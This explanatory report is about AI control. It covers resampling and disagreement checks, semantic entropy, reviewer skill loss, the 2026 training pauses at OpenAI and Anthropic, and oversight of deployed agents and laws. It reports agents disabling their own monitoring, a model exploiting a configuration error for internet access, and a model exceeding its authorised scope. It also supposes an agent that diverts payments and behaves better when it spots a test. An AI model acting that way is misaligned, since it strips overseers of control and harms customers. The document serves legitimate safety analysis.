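Engineers used repetition to overcome random faults long before language models existed. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* began as lectures in 1952 and appeared in print in 1956. His basic idea was to feed the same data to three identical machines and accept the result that at least two of them gave. If each machine errs independently with probability η, and the vote itself never fails, the majority is wrong with probability

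3η² − 2η³.

A majority vote over three independent samples reduces an error rate of 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent and leaves a rate of 50 per cent unchanged. It raises a rate of 90 per cent to 97 per cent, because most of the samples are then likely to be wrong.

Von Neumann also allowed for faults in the parts that count the votes, and showed that the method cannot control errors unless those parts fail less than one time in six. High reliability required extensive duplication. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from components that failed once in 200 operations, would need about 14,000 copies of every part to run for an average of eight hours between errors.

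His calculations assumed that a component's chance of failing never changes, which he called unrealistic because it may depend on the inputs and on what happened before. He also warned that an error may affect a machine's later behavior. In one of his examples, a circuit that should fire at every other moment makes one error, then fires at the wrong moments until it makes another. An AI agent that deletes the wrong file creates a similar problem, because every later draw starts with the file missing.

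Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used repetition to solve the Towers of Hanoi with a language model. In this puzzle, the player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Their version had 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time and kept drawing answers until one had come up three more times than any other. Software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and drew again. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

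If the model gives the right move with probability q, and its wrong answers are all the same, the right move wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)ᵏ).

If q, the chance that a single draw gives the right move, is 99.9 per cent and a move needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong move wins about once in a billion steps. If q is 40 per cent, the right move wins only 23 per cent of the time, so voting does worse than a single draw.

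Meyerson and colleagues checked whether errors recurred on the same steps. In two runs on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, one step needed 18 rounds of sampling. When the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict. The puzzle also suits voting unusually well, because each step had one right move and the instructions told the model the strategy. In most office work or programming, many actions would be acceptable.

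### Disagreement as a warning

A developer can also compare the draws without a monitor. If the model's first action is harmful, a second draw from the same situation is harmless with probability 1 − p. The two draws would then differ 99 times in 100 if p is 1 per cent, but one time in ten if p is 90 per cent. Software could detect the difference and raise an alarm, but the alarm would not show which action was harmful, and harmless actions that differed would also trigger it.

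Researchers first sampled several answers to the same question to find and reduce honest mistakes. Mehta reports that self-consistency, a 2022 method that has a model reason through a question several times and takes the most common answer, raised accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) looked for "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model is asked again. For instance, a model asked which protein a certain cancer drug targets may name the right variant in one answer and a different one in the next.

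Their method draws ten answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are. In its simplest form, if a group contains a share s of the answers,

entropy = −Σ s log₂ s,

where Σ means adding up over all groups. Ten answers with one meaning give zero, and an even split between two meanings gives one. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79 per cent of the time. A version that compared exact wording managed 69 per cent. Grouping by meaning can still raise false alarms. In one case, the method treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

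Farquhar and colleagues excluded models that are consistently wrong and models that lie in pursuit of a reward. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested the method on the first problem. They drew 15 extra answers to each question a model had got wrong, and separated the errors that recurred in all 15 from those that varied. On varying errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On consistent errors, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may therefore be ones that resampling cannot reveal.

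Tan and colleagues found that one model's consistent errors seldom carry over to another. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. Sampling a different model may therefore reveal more than resampling the same one, although different models' failures are also correlated.

For agents that take several steps, disagreement between attempts seems more useful for deciding when to stop than for choosing an answer. In Mehta's experiment, taking the majority answer of three attempts raised accuracy by two percentage points at most. Accepting an answer only when all three attempts agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, to 87 or 88 per cent, but those models then answered only 54 to 62 per cent of the questions. The fourth model gained about one point. On 5.5 to 10 per cent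 of questions, depending on the model, the agent took nearly the same steps each time and reached a wrong answer. Agreement helps partly because it picks out easy questions, and for Claude, consistency was no longer linked to accuracy once Mehta controlled for difficulty.

These rates would produce far too many alarms for human auditors to review. For every model, the three attempts disagreed on at least 35 per cent of questions. If a million daily actions varied as much, the company would have at least 350,000 alarms a day, nearly all of them triggered by harmless actions.

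Comparing only part of each action might reduce the number. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, scored how closely agents repeated themselves, with 1 meaning identical behaviour. The agents scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for entering the same details into those tools. Agents that used their tools consistently were right 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 61.2 per cent for the others, while variation in the details had no clear relation to success. A developer looking for honest mistakes could therefore ignore the details. Sabotage may depend on them, because a legitimate payment and a theft can use the same tool and differ only in the account number.

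### Costs, delays and actions that cannot be undone

Replacing only flagged actions adds little to the cost of running the model. In the first worked example, the software makes one extra draw for every 40 actions, which raises the cost by about 2.5 per cent. Comparing every action with a second draw doubles the cost of running the model, so a company with a million copies at work would need enough chips for a million more. Mehta put the price of three attempts at 3 to 15 cents a question. A million questions a day would then cost $30,000 to $150,000 a day, two-thirds of it for the extra attempts.

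*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimated semantic entropy equally well with 41 per cent fewer answers on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained a small detector to predict the entropy from the model's internal activity, which avoids repeated sampling during use. Both methods still measure disagreement between answers, so neither would help if the model's answers were consistently harmful.

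A few samples also give only a rough idea of how a model behaves. Mehta calculates that three samples are too few to give a useful guarantee about how often the model would produce its most common answer. Even with 20, the estimate could be off by 30 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

If the company has enough chips, it can make several draws at once, as Meyerson and colleagues did, and lose little time. But a replacement can be drawn only after the monitor has checked the original action, so in the first worked example a 100-step task would pause for a new draw two or three times on average. Stopping a comparison early saves little, because when Mehta compared attempts at their second step, agreement predicted success barely better than chance for two models and no better than chance for the other two.

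Resampling, like any check on irreversible actions, has to happen before the actions take effect. OpenAI tests its models for destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions and data loss. Software can hold a proposed payment, sample the model again and carry out only one of the two actions.

Comparing whole tasks is harder, because the model must see the result of each step before it can choose the next. If both attempts used the real payment system, the company might pay a bill twice. If they shared a database, the first could change what the second found. Mehta avoided these problems by using tools that only read from a fixed collection of articles. A developer could run the second attempt on a copy of the company's systems, but a copy cannot supply a customer's reply to an email. A capable model might also recognise the copy as a test and behave better there.

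## Developers that depend on their own models, and the pauses of 2026

All four checks assume that people can judge the flagged cases and that the company can stop the model if the danger is real. AI developers are a good test of both assumptions because they use their own models to build the next ones. In 2026, two of them paused some of that work.

### How much of the work the models do

Anthropic has its Claude models write most of its software. Their share was about 80 per cent by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By Anthropic's own count, it was in the low single digits before February 2025. The increase shows how much of the writing Anthropic has handed over, but it is weaker evidence of whether the company could manage without Claude, because much code is routine and staff may still decide what to build and whether it works.

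In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure of its reliance on its own models, estimating that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. A model that leads a task still works under human supervision, and Anthropic said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so the true share could be lower if they favour work by similar models, as the judges in Goel and colleagues' experiments did.

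In November, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do, published an outside estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed Anthropic staff between 12 August and 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

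These figures give a rough idea of what Anthropic would lose by withdrawing models from its research. Let S be the current pace as a multiple of the earlier one, and a the share of the increase that comes from AI. Then

pace without that contribution = 1 + (1 − a)(S − 1).

With a at 80 per cent, METR's range gives the following results.

| Current pace, as a multiple of the earlier one | Pace without the AI contribution | Share of current pace lost |
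|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 53% |

On the middle estimate, Anthropic would improve its models 40 per cent more slowly than it does now, but still slightly faster than it did until October 2025. However, a competitor that kept its models and worked at Anthropic's present pace would move two-thirds faster than Anthropic. Cotra expected this kind of pressure to stop a company from shutting a model down.

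The real loss could be larger, because staff already had some AI help in the earlier period and a company that has reorganised its work around models cannot immediately return to its old methods. The loss could also be smaller, because METR's estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

Researchers at Anthropic told METR that the models had so far contributed to research mainly as assistants. The models had made few fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that these would soon matter more. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that forecast. A researcher who directs a model's work is well placed to notice when it goes wrong, as long as they still look at the details.

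Employees' own impressions are a poor measure of reliance. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report. Its objections included the sample size, the survey's framing and earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

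METR's estimate is hard to check too, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to verify. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

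### Why review becomes the slow step

As Claude produces more code, human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, The Next Web reports. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If that part originally takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

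Suppose a team used to spend 60 hours writing a piece of software and 40 hours reviewing it. If a model makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 46, including 40 hours of review, so the team works about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the team would work only 2.5 times as fast.

In the same example, relying on the model also gives the team more reason to shorten review. Halving the review time would have saved 20 hours out of 100, or 20 per cent, before the team used the model, and would now save 20 hours out of 46, or 43 per cent. The managers may care about safety as much as ever, but each hour of review now delays more work. The falling share of human-reviewed changes at the company that He and colleagues studied fits this pattern.

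Models can take over some of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the materials behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and 15 months later they had reached the top of the scale. Such reruns help catch honest mistakes, but a program can reproduce its published results perfectly and still contain a hidden fault that those results do not reveal.

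Casper and Mindermann warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. For example, one model might write a monitor, another choose the cases to test it on and a third summarise the results. An employee could then see that the false alarm rate had fallen without knowing whether the monitor had improved or had stopped flagging something important. Casper and Mindermann call for research on how to verify AI supervisors, and suggest using AI systems that cannot take actions as safer guardrails for agents.

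In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened some of its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A monitor's measured detection rate is of little use if the models it checks can alter the monitor. A developer can keep the monitor's code, threshold and logs outside those models' permissions, and require a person to approve any change to them, as with an irreversible action. This adds to the human review queue, but monitoring should change much less often than ordinary software.

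### Whether reviewers keep the skill to judge

Waiting for a person to approve a change helps only if that person can tell a good change from a bad one. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox argues that people keep this ability only through practice. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them may lose the ability to spot a strategic omission. Reviewers of AI research could have the same difficulty, because a model could do harm by leaving out a safety test as well as by adding a fault.

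The article's evidence supports its argument only indirectly. It mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. In some scenarios, error rates were around 55 per cent even though the pilots had the information they needed to notice the error. These studies are evidence of automation bias, but the pilots may have kept all their skill. The distinction matters for a developer because reviewers need months of practice to regain a lost skill, but can resume checking the next day if they have only stopped looking.

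The article also cites Anthropic's Economic Index, which found that people use AI mostly in mid-to-high-wage knowledge work such as software development. Oversight in this kind of work depends on expert judgement, but Anthropic declined to predict a widespread loss of skill.

Even reviewers who keep all their skill may have good reason to defer to a model. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, human experts answer about 65 per cent of questions correctly, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94 per cent. If their errors are independent, then when exactly one of them is right, it will be the model about 89 per cent of the time. An expert who always accepts the model's answer will therefore be right more often than one who relies on their own judgement, but will never catch the model's mistakes.

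A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide this problem. If a model is right 94 per cent of the time, a reviewer who approves every answer makes the right decision 94 per cent of the time but detects none of the model's errors. Exam scores are only a rough guide to reviewing ability, since checking a proposed answer may be easier than finding one. The World Economic Forum article itself cautions that the comparison between people and models on this test is not perfectly clean.

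It proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. A developer could test this by giving its reviewers planted faults, some to examine with a model's help and others without. If the detection rate without help fell from year to year while the rate with help stayed the same, the developer would be growing more dependent even though its usual safety figures looked steady.

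### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI paused first, after the attack by its agents in July. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused efforts to train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and had moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. According to OpenAI's own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

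Anthropic announced a partial pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, covered more of its work than the first. After a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as internal use of them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in development in three months.

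That halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after tightening its security controls. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier model training.

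In the same period, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Anthropic delayed more work in November, though not because of an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, Amodei explains in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with the progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause"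 and postponed training a new AI model*.

Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. UNN adds that the company fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

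Anthropic also held back some newer models from general release but kept selling its existing products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the company released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. By early December, OpenAI had resumed the work it stopped in September, while Anthropic's pretraining was still on hold.

### What it costs to stop

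Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay, because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week standstill would erase almost half its lead. At twice the earlier pace of research, a six-week pause also loses as much progress as a pause of about 12 weeks would have before. Each week of pausing therefore loses more progress as models speed up research, although the smaller projects that continued would have reduced the loss in this case.

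Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

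Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the November delay made headlines. A major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

A higher cost means that a company needs stronger evidence before it will stop a model. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that withdrawing it would prevent, and W the cost of withdrawal. Stopping the model is worthwhile if qH is greater than W, which means

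q > W / H.

If H is $100 billion and W is $100 million, a probability of danger above one in a thousand justifies stopping the model. If growing reliance raises W to $10 billion, the probability has to be above one in ten. In the earlier example, about 0.09 per cent of the trusted monitor's alarms were genuine. If a genuine alarm means that the model is dangerous, one alarm falls just short of the first threshold. To reach the second, investigators would have to find evidence that raised the probability more than a hundredfold while the model was still running.

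The company also bears all of W but only part of H, because much of the harm would fall on other people. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore wait for more evidence than the public would want.

A developer can lower W by stopping less, for example by pausing one training run, removing a model's internet access or going back to an earlier version. It can also act before a release, when no customer has built anything on the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. All the pauses of 2026 were limited in one of these ways. They show that the two companies would accept the cost of a partial stop, which is more than Cotra's scenario might suggest. They do not show what either company would do if the only safe response were to withdraw a model that earned much of its revenue.

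### How far the pauses test withdrawal

OpenAI's September pause comes closest to the withdrawal that a control protocol may require, because staff lost access for 11 days to tools they used in their own work. But people can postpone a lot of work for that long, and the restriction applied only to the most capable models, so staff may have used older ones. Public services also continued, so customers did not have to find substitutes and OpenAI did not learn how many would have left.

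The September incident was also easier to judge than many flagged cases would be. A security team can check records to see whether a model reached the internet, and few people would dispute that it should not have done so. A reviewer who cannot understand a change to a training program has a harder task. If suspicion about such a change were the only warning sign, people at the company might not agree that anything had happened, let alone stop work for 11 days.

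Even the decision to resume depended partly on AI. The Tribune reports that OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its strengthened security and then repaired the weaknesses they found. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV. Using models made sense because they can test far more possibilities than people can in 11 days. For the same reason, a company may need its models' help to establish that it is safe to turn them back on.

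Anthropic has adopted a rule that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

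The amount of progress lost during the wait depends on how much better the new model is. If it makes research 20 per cent faster than its predecessor did, a 14-day wait loses just over two days of progress, and a wait of 60 to 90 days loses 10 to 15. The loss is small because staff still have the previous model. The rule can therefore show whether Anthropic can manage without its newest model for two weeks, but it provides little evidence of how Anthropic would manage without any models.

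Tech Trenches notes that alignment, security and safety work is exempt from the wait. The exemption lets a better model strengthen the company's defences sooner, but it also gives the newest and least familiar model early access to the systems meant to contain it. A developer that treated the model as untrusted could instead use it during the 14 days to look for faults in those systems, where people can confirm each finding, and have an older model or a person make the changes.

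Outsiders cannot easily verify a pause. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Its author still believes that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could more easily see whether a training run had stopped. Casper and Mindermann also point to hardware mechanisms that could let a company prove it was keeping a commitment without exposing confidential information.

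Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants legislation to impose speed limits on every frontier developer, since voluntary steps bind only the companies that take them. A shared limit would also reduce W, because a company that paused would lose less ground to its competitors, but it would not reduce the other part of W, the work that staff can no longer do without a model.

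A developer could measure that part by extending the fallback drills in Google DeepMind's safety plan. It could withdraw every model from one department for a month and record which projects stopped, which safety checks nobody could run, and how many faults the staff found without them.

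## Models used outside the developer's control

During such a drill, the developer controls the computers, the records and the staff. Once customers use a model for their own work, other people control some or all of these. The four checks then work only if somebody has:

- complete logs of the task, the model's actions and their results
- the power to delay or block an action, which resampling also needs
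- people who know the work well enough to review flagged and random cases
- a way to stop every copy of the model.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If each made only one request a week and a monitor flagged one in a thousand harmless requests, reviewers would receive about 800,000 false alarms a week. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take almost 1,700 full-time staff.

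The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. The consulting firm McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. These surveys count users, so they show little about how much work models do unsupervised.

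### One payments agent in three settings

Suppose a company uses an agent to read suppliers' invoices, match them to orders and arrange payment. If the model is misaligned, it might occasionally change the account number on a genuine invoice, perhaps to pay for unmonitored computing power. The table shows who could meet each need, depending on how the company uses the model.

| Need | Service the developer hosts | Agent in the customer's systems | Downloaded weights |
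|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Developer has the requests, customer has the payments | Split between developer, customer and bank | Customer, if it keeps them |
| Power to delay or block | Developer and customer | Customer, if it limits the agent's permissions | Customer |
| People to review | Both, but only the customer knows the suppliers | Mainly the customer | Customer, if it has the staff |
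| A way to stop every copy | Developer | Developer, except for actions already under way | Nobody |

With a hosted service, an employee might upload invoices to the developer's website, receive a list of payments and enter them at the bank. The developer can log every request, check each answer before sending it and withdraw the model from all customers at once. But its monitor cannot detect a wrong account number without the supplier's details. The customer has those details but sees only the finished list, not the steps that produced it. Resampling may help if the model changes the number only rarely. The employee might also notice a wrong number, but someone who copies out 200 payments a day may soon stop comparing them with the invoices.

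An agent connected to a company's bank and accounting software can make payments without an employee carrying them out. The model usually still runs on the developer's servers, but its actions take effect in the customer's systems. The developer's logs show that the model requested a payment, while the bank's records show where the money went. Whether a payment waits for approval depends on how the customer set up the agent. The customer could hold any payment to a new account until someone had phoned the supplier, which would catch a changed account number whatever the model's motives. If the customer gave the agent full access to save time, the payment would go through without that check.

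The developer can refuse the agent's requests, which stops every copy from making new decisions. However, a payment the agent scheduled for Friday will still go out, and a small program it wrote and left running may send others. Only the customer can cancel these payments. Casper and Mindermann include least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), traceable identity and interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. They note that developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects all bear responsibility, and that none of them can make an agent safe alone.

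A company can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on its own computers. A careful company may have better checks this way than a hosted service would allow. It can log everything, pause any action and draw as many new samples as its chips permit. It can keep the same version for years, so its test results do not go out of date when the developer releases a new one. It can also use another developer's open-weight model as a monitor without sending data such as invoices to an outsider.

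A careless company may have no checks, because the weights do not come with a control protocol. The developer has no logs of the company's use and cannot step in. It also cannot stop every copy, because it does not know where they all are. Casper and Mindermann warn that the risks spread irreversibly once a developer releases the weights, and that users can remove built-in safeguards fairly easily. They consider careful filtering of the training data the hardest safeguard to remove. Filtering can keep knowledge about weapons out of a model, but it does not prevent sabotage that takes no special knowledge, such as changing an account number.

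Customers can also alter the model itself. The International AI Safety Report describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further) to write insecure code. A developer's tests of the original model may therefore be a poor guide to how a version that a customer has adapted for accounting behaves.

According to Casper and Mindermann, open-weight models were three to 12 months behind the most capable closed models by mid-2026, depending on the ability. In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report had put the gap at less than a year and found that it had shortened. A developer may put a control protocol around a new model that it considers too capable to trust. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a similarly capable model without the protocol within about a year, so the protocol gives other people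 time to prepare but no lasting protection.

### Harm spread across many customers

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same payments agent, each for 10,000 payments a month. The agent diverts one $500 payment from each company every month, a total of $5 million a month. It also makes an unintentional mistake in one payment out of a thousand, or about ten a month at each company.

With the 1 per cent random audits described earlier, a company has a 0.8 per cent chance of finding the diverted payment in a given month, so about 80 of the 10,000 companies will find one. Each will probably recover the money, assume it was a mistake and carry on, because honest mistakes are ten times as common as diverted payments.

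The companies could learn more by pooling their reports. Together they find about 880 wrong payments a month, compared with 800 if the agent made only honest mistakes. Let N be the number of companies, e the number of honest mistakes each expects to find in a month, and h the number of diverted payments each expects to find. The total number of honest mistakes varies by chance by about √(Ne), so

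excess relative to chance variation = Nh / √(Ne) = √N × h / √e.

Here e is 0.08 and h is 0.008. For a single company, the excess is 0.03 times the usual variation, far too small to notice. For all 10,000 companies together, it is 2.8 times the usual variation, which chance alone would seldom produce. If only one company in ten sends in reports, the figure falls to 0.9, and the thefts again can't be distinguished from chance.

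Even the full count would be ambiguous, because the agent's rate of honest errors might have risen from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent after an update. The details of the reports would be more useful. If five companies had paid the same unknown account, an investigator wouldn't need statistics. A capable model could use a different account each time, but opening thousands of accounts would leave other traces.

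The developer of a hosted model holds every customer's requests, so it could look for such patterns itself. But it usually learns that a payment was wrong only if the customer reports it, and it has a commercial reason to classify doubtful cases as honest mistakes. Companies that run downloaded weights may have nobody to report to. The law firm DLA Piper recommends that companies record each time staff override an AI system and use patterns of disagreement to improve its monitoring. Companies could also send those records, with names and invoices removed, to an industry body. Casper and Mindermann call for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, but a company that lost $500 would not consider the loss a serious incident.

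### What the laws require, and when

Lawmakers have begun to require some of these checks, but in December 2026 neither the EU's human oversight rules nor the Illinois audits had taken effect.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can monitor them for anomalies, override their output, stop them in a safe state and stay alert to automation bias. These requirements would give a customer much of what a control protocol needs, though not a way to stop every copy. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must also confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though policing and border control can be exempt from this check.

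The AI Act article's stated aim is to reduce risks from a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. Someone watching for anomalies might notice a misaligned model's action, but the article does not require any defence against a system that hides what it is doing. As the World Economic Forum article points out, a law can guarantee people the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when they should. The Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models come closer to addressing misalignment, because the accompanying 2025 code of practice lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

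Article 14 would probably not cover the payments agent. A stand-alone system is high-risk only if its use matches a listed purpose in one of eight areas, according to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The list includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, but not paying suppliers. Under draft EU guidelines, one listed function makes the whole system high-risk, as the law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains. An agent that also assessed individuals for credit would therefore need human oversight, as would one that decided who receives public benefits, an example in the European Commission's *Essential Services*. Classification depends mainly on the purpose the supplier states. A system does not become high-risk just because its developer cannot trust the underlying model.

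Suppliers of high-risk systems also have more time to comply than lawmakers first planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites compliance problems caused by late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems already in use when the rules start must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

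Before the final vote, Soares warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026) that the delays could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside the rules. However, suppliers often replace the model inside a product, and regulators might treat a new model as a significant change.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and its first provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors every year, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The framework must cover the risk that a model in internal use gets round its oversight. Developers must also tell the state within 72 hours if they have good reason to believe that a model, outside a test, has deceived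 them to evade their controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only a few models pass the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

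The law's definition of catastrophe leaves out harm spread in small amounts across many customers. *SB0315*, the text Illinois lawmakers sent to the governor, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. An earlier version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or its user, so harm by a model that escaped from a customer could count. At $5 million a month, the payments agent would take almost 17 years to divert $1 billion, and a court might not treat two million payments as one incident. The reporting rule also covers deceiving the developer, so an agent that deceived only its customers might not trigger it.

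The auditors would check whether a developer complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, but they would not have to examine a sample of its models' actions. The earlier version of the bill bars developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result. This removes one obvious way to pay an auditor for the kind of silence Tirole described, but the developer still chooses which auditor to hire the next year. During the debate, the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

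Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

The earlier version of the bill also includes a limited form of pooled reporting. Members of the public can report incidents to the state's emergency management agency, which must give lawmakers an anonymised summary every year from 2029. But the person reporting must explain why the incident meets the law's definition, which a customer with one misdirected payment could not do.

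President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The companies could use these to look for misalignment, but no court can make them do so.

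The Accord concerns how developers run themselves, so it does not give customers logs or a way to block actions. It also does not cover companies that did not sign, such as the Chinese firm Xiaomi, whose latest release VentureBeat that month called the top open-weight model.

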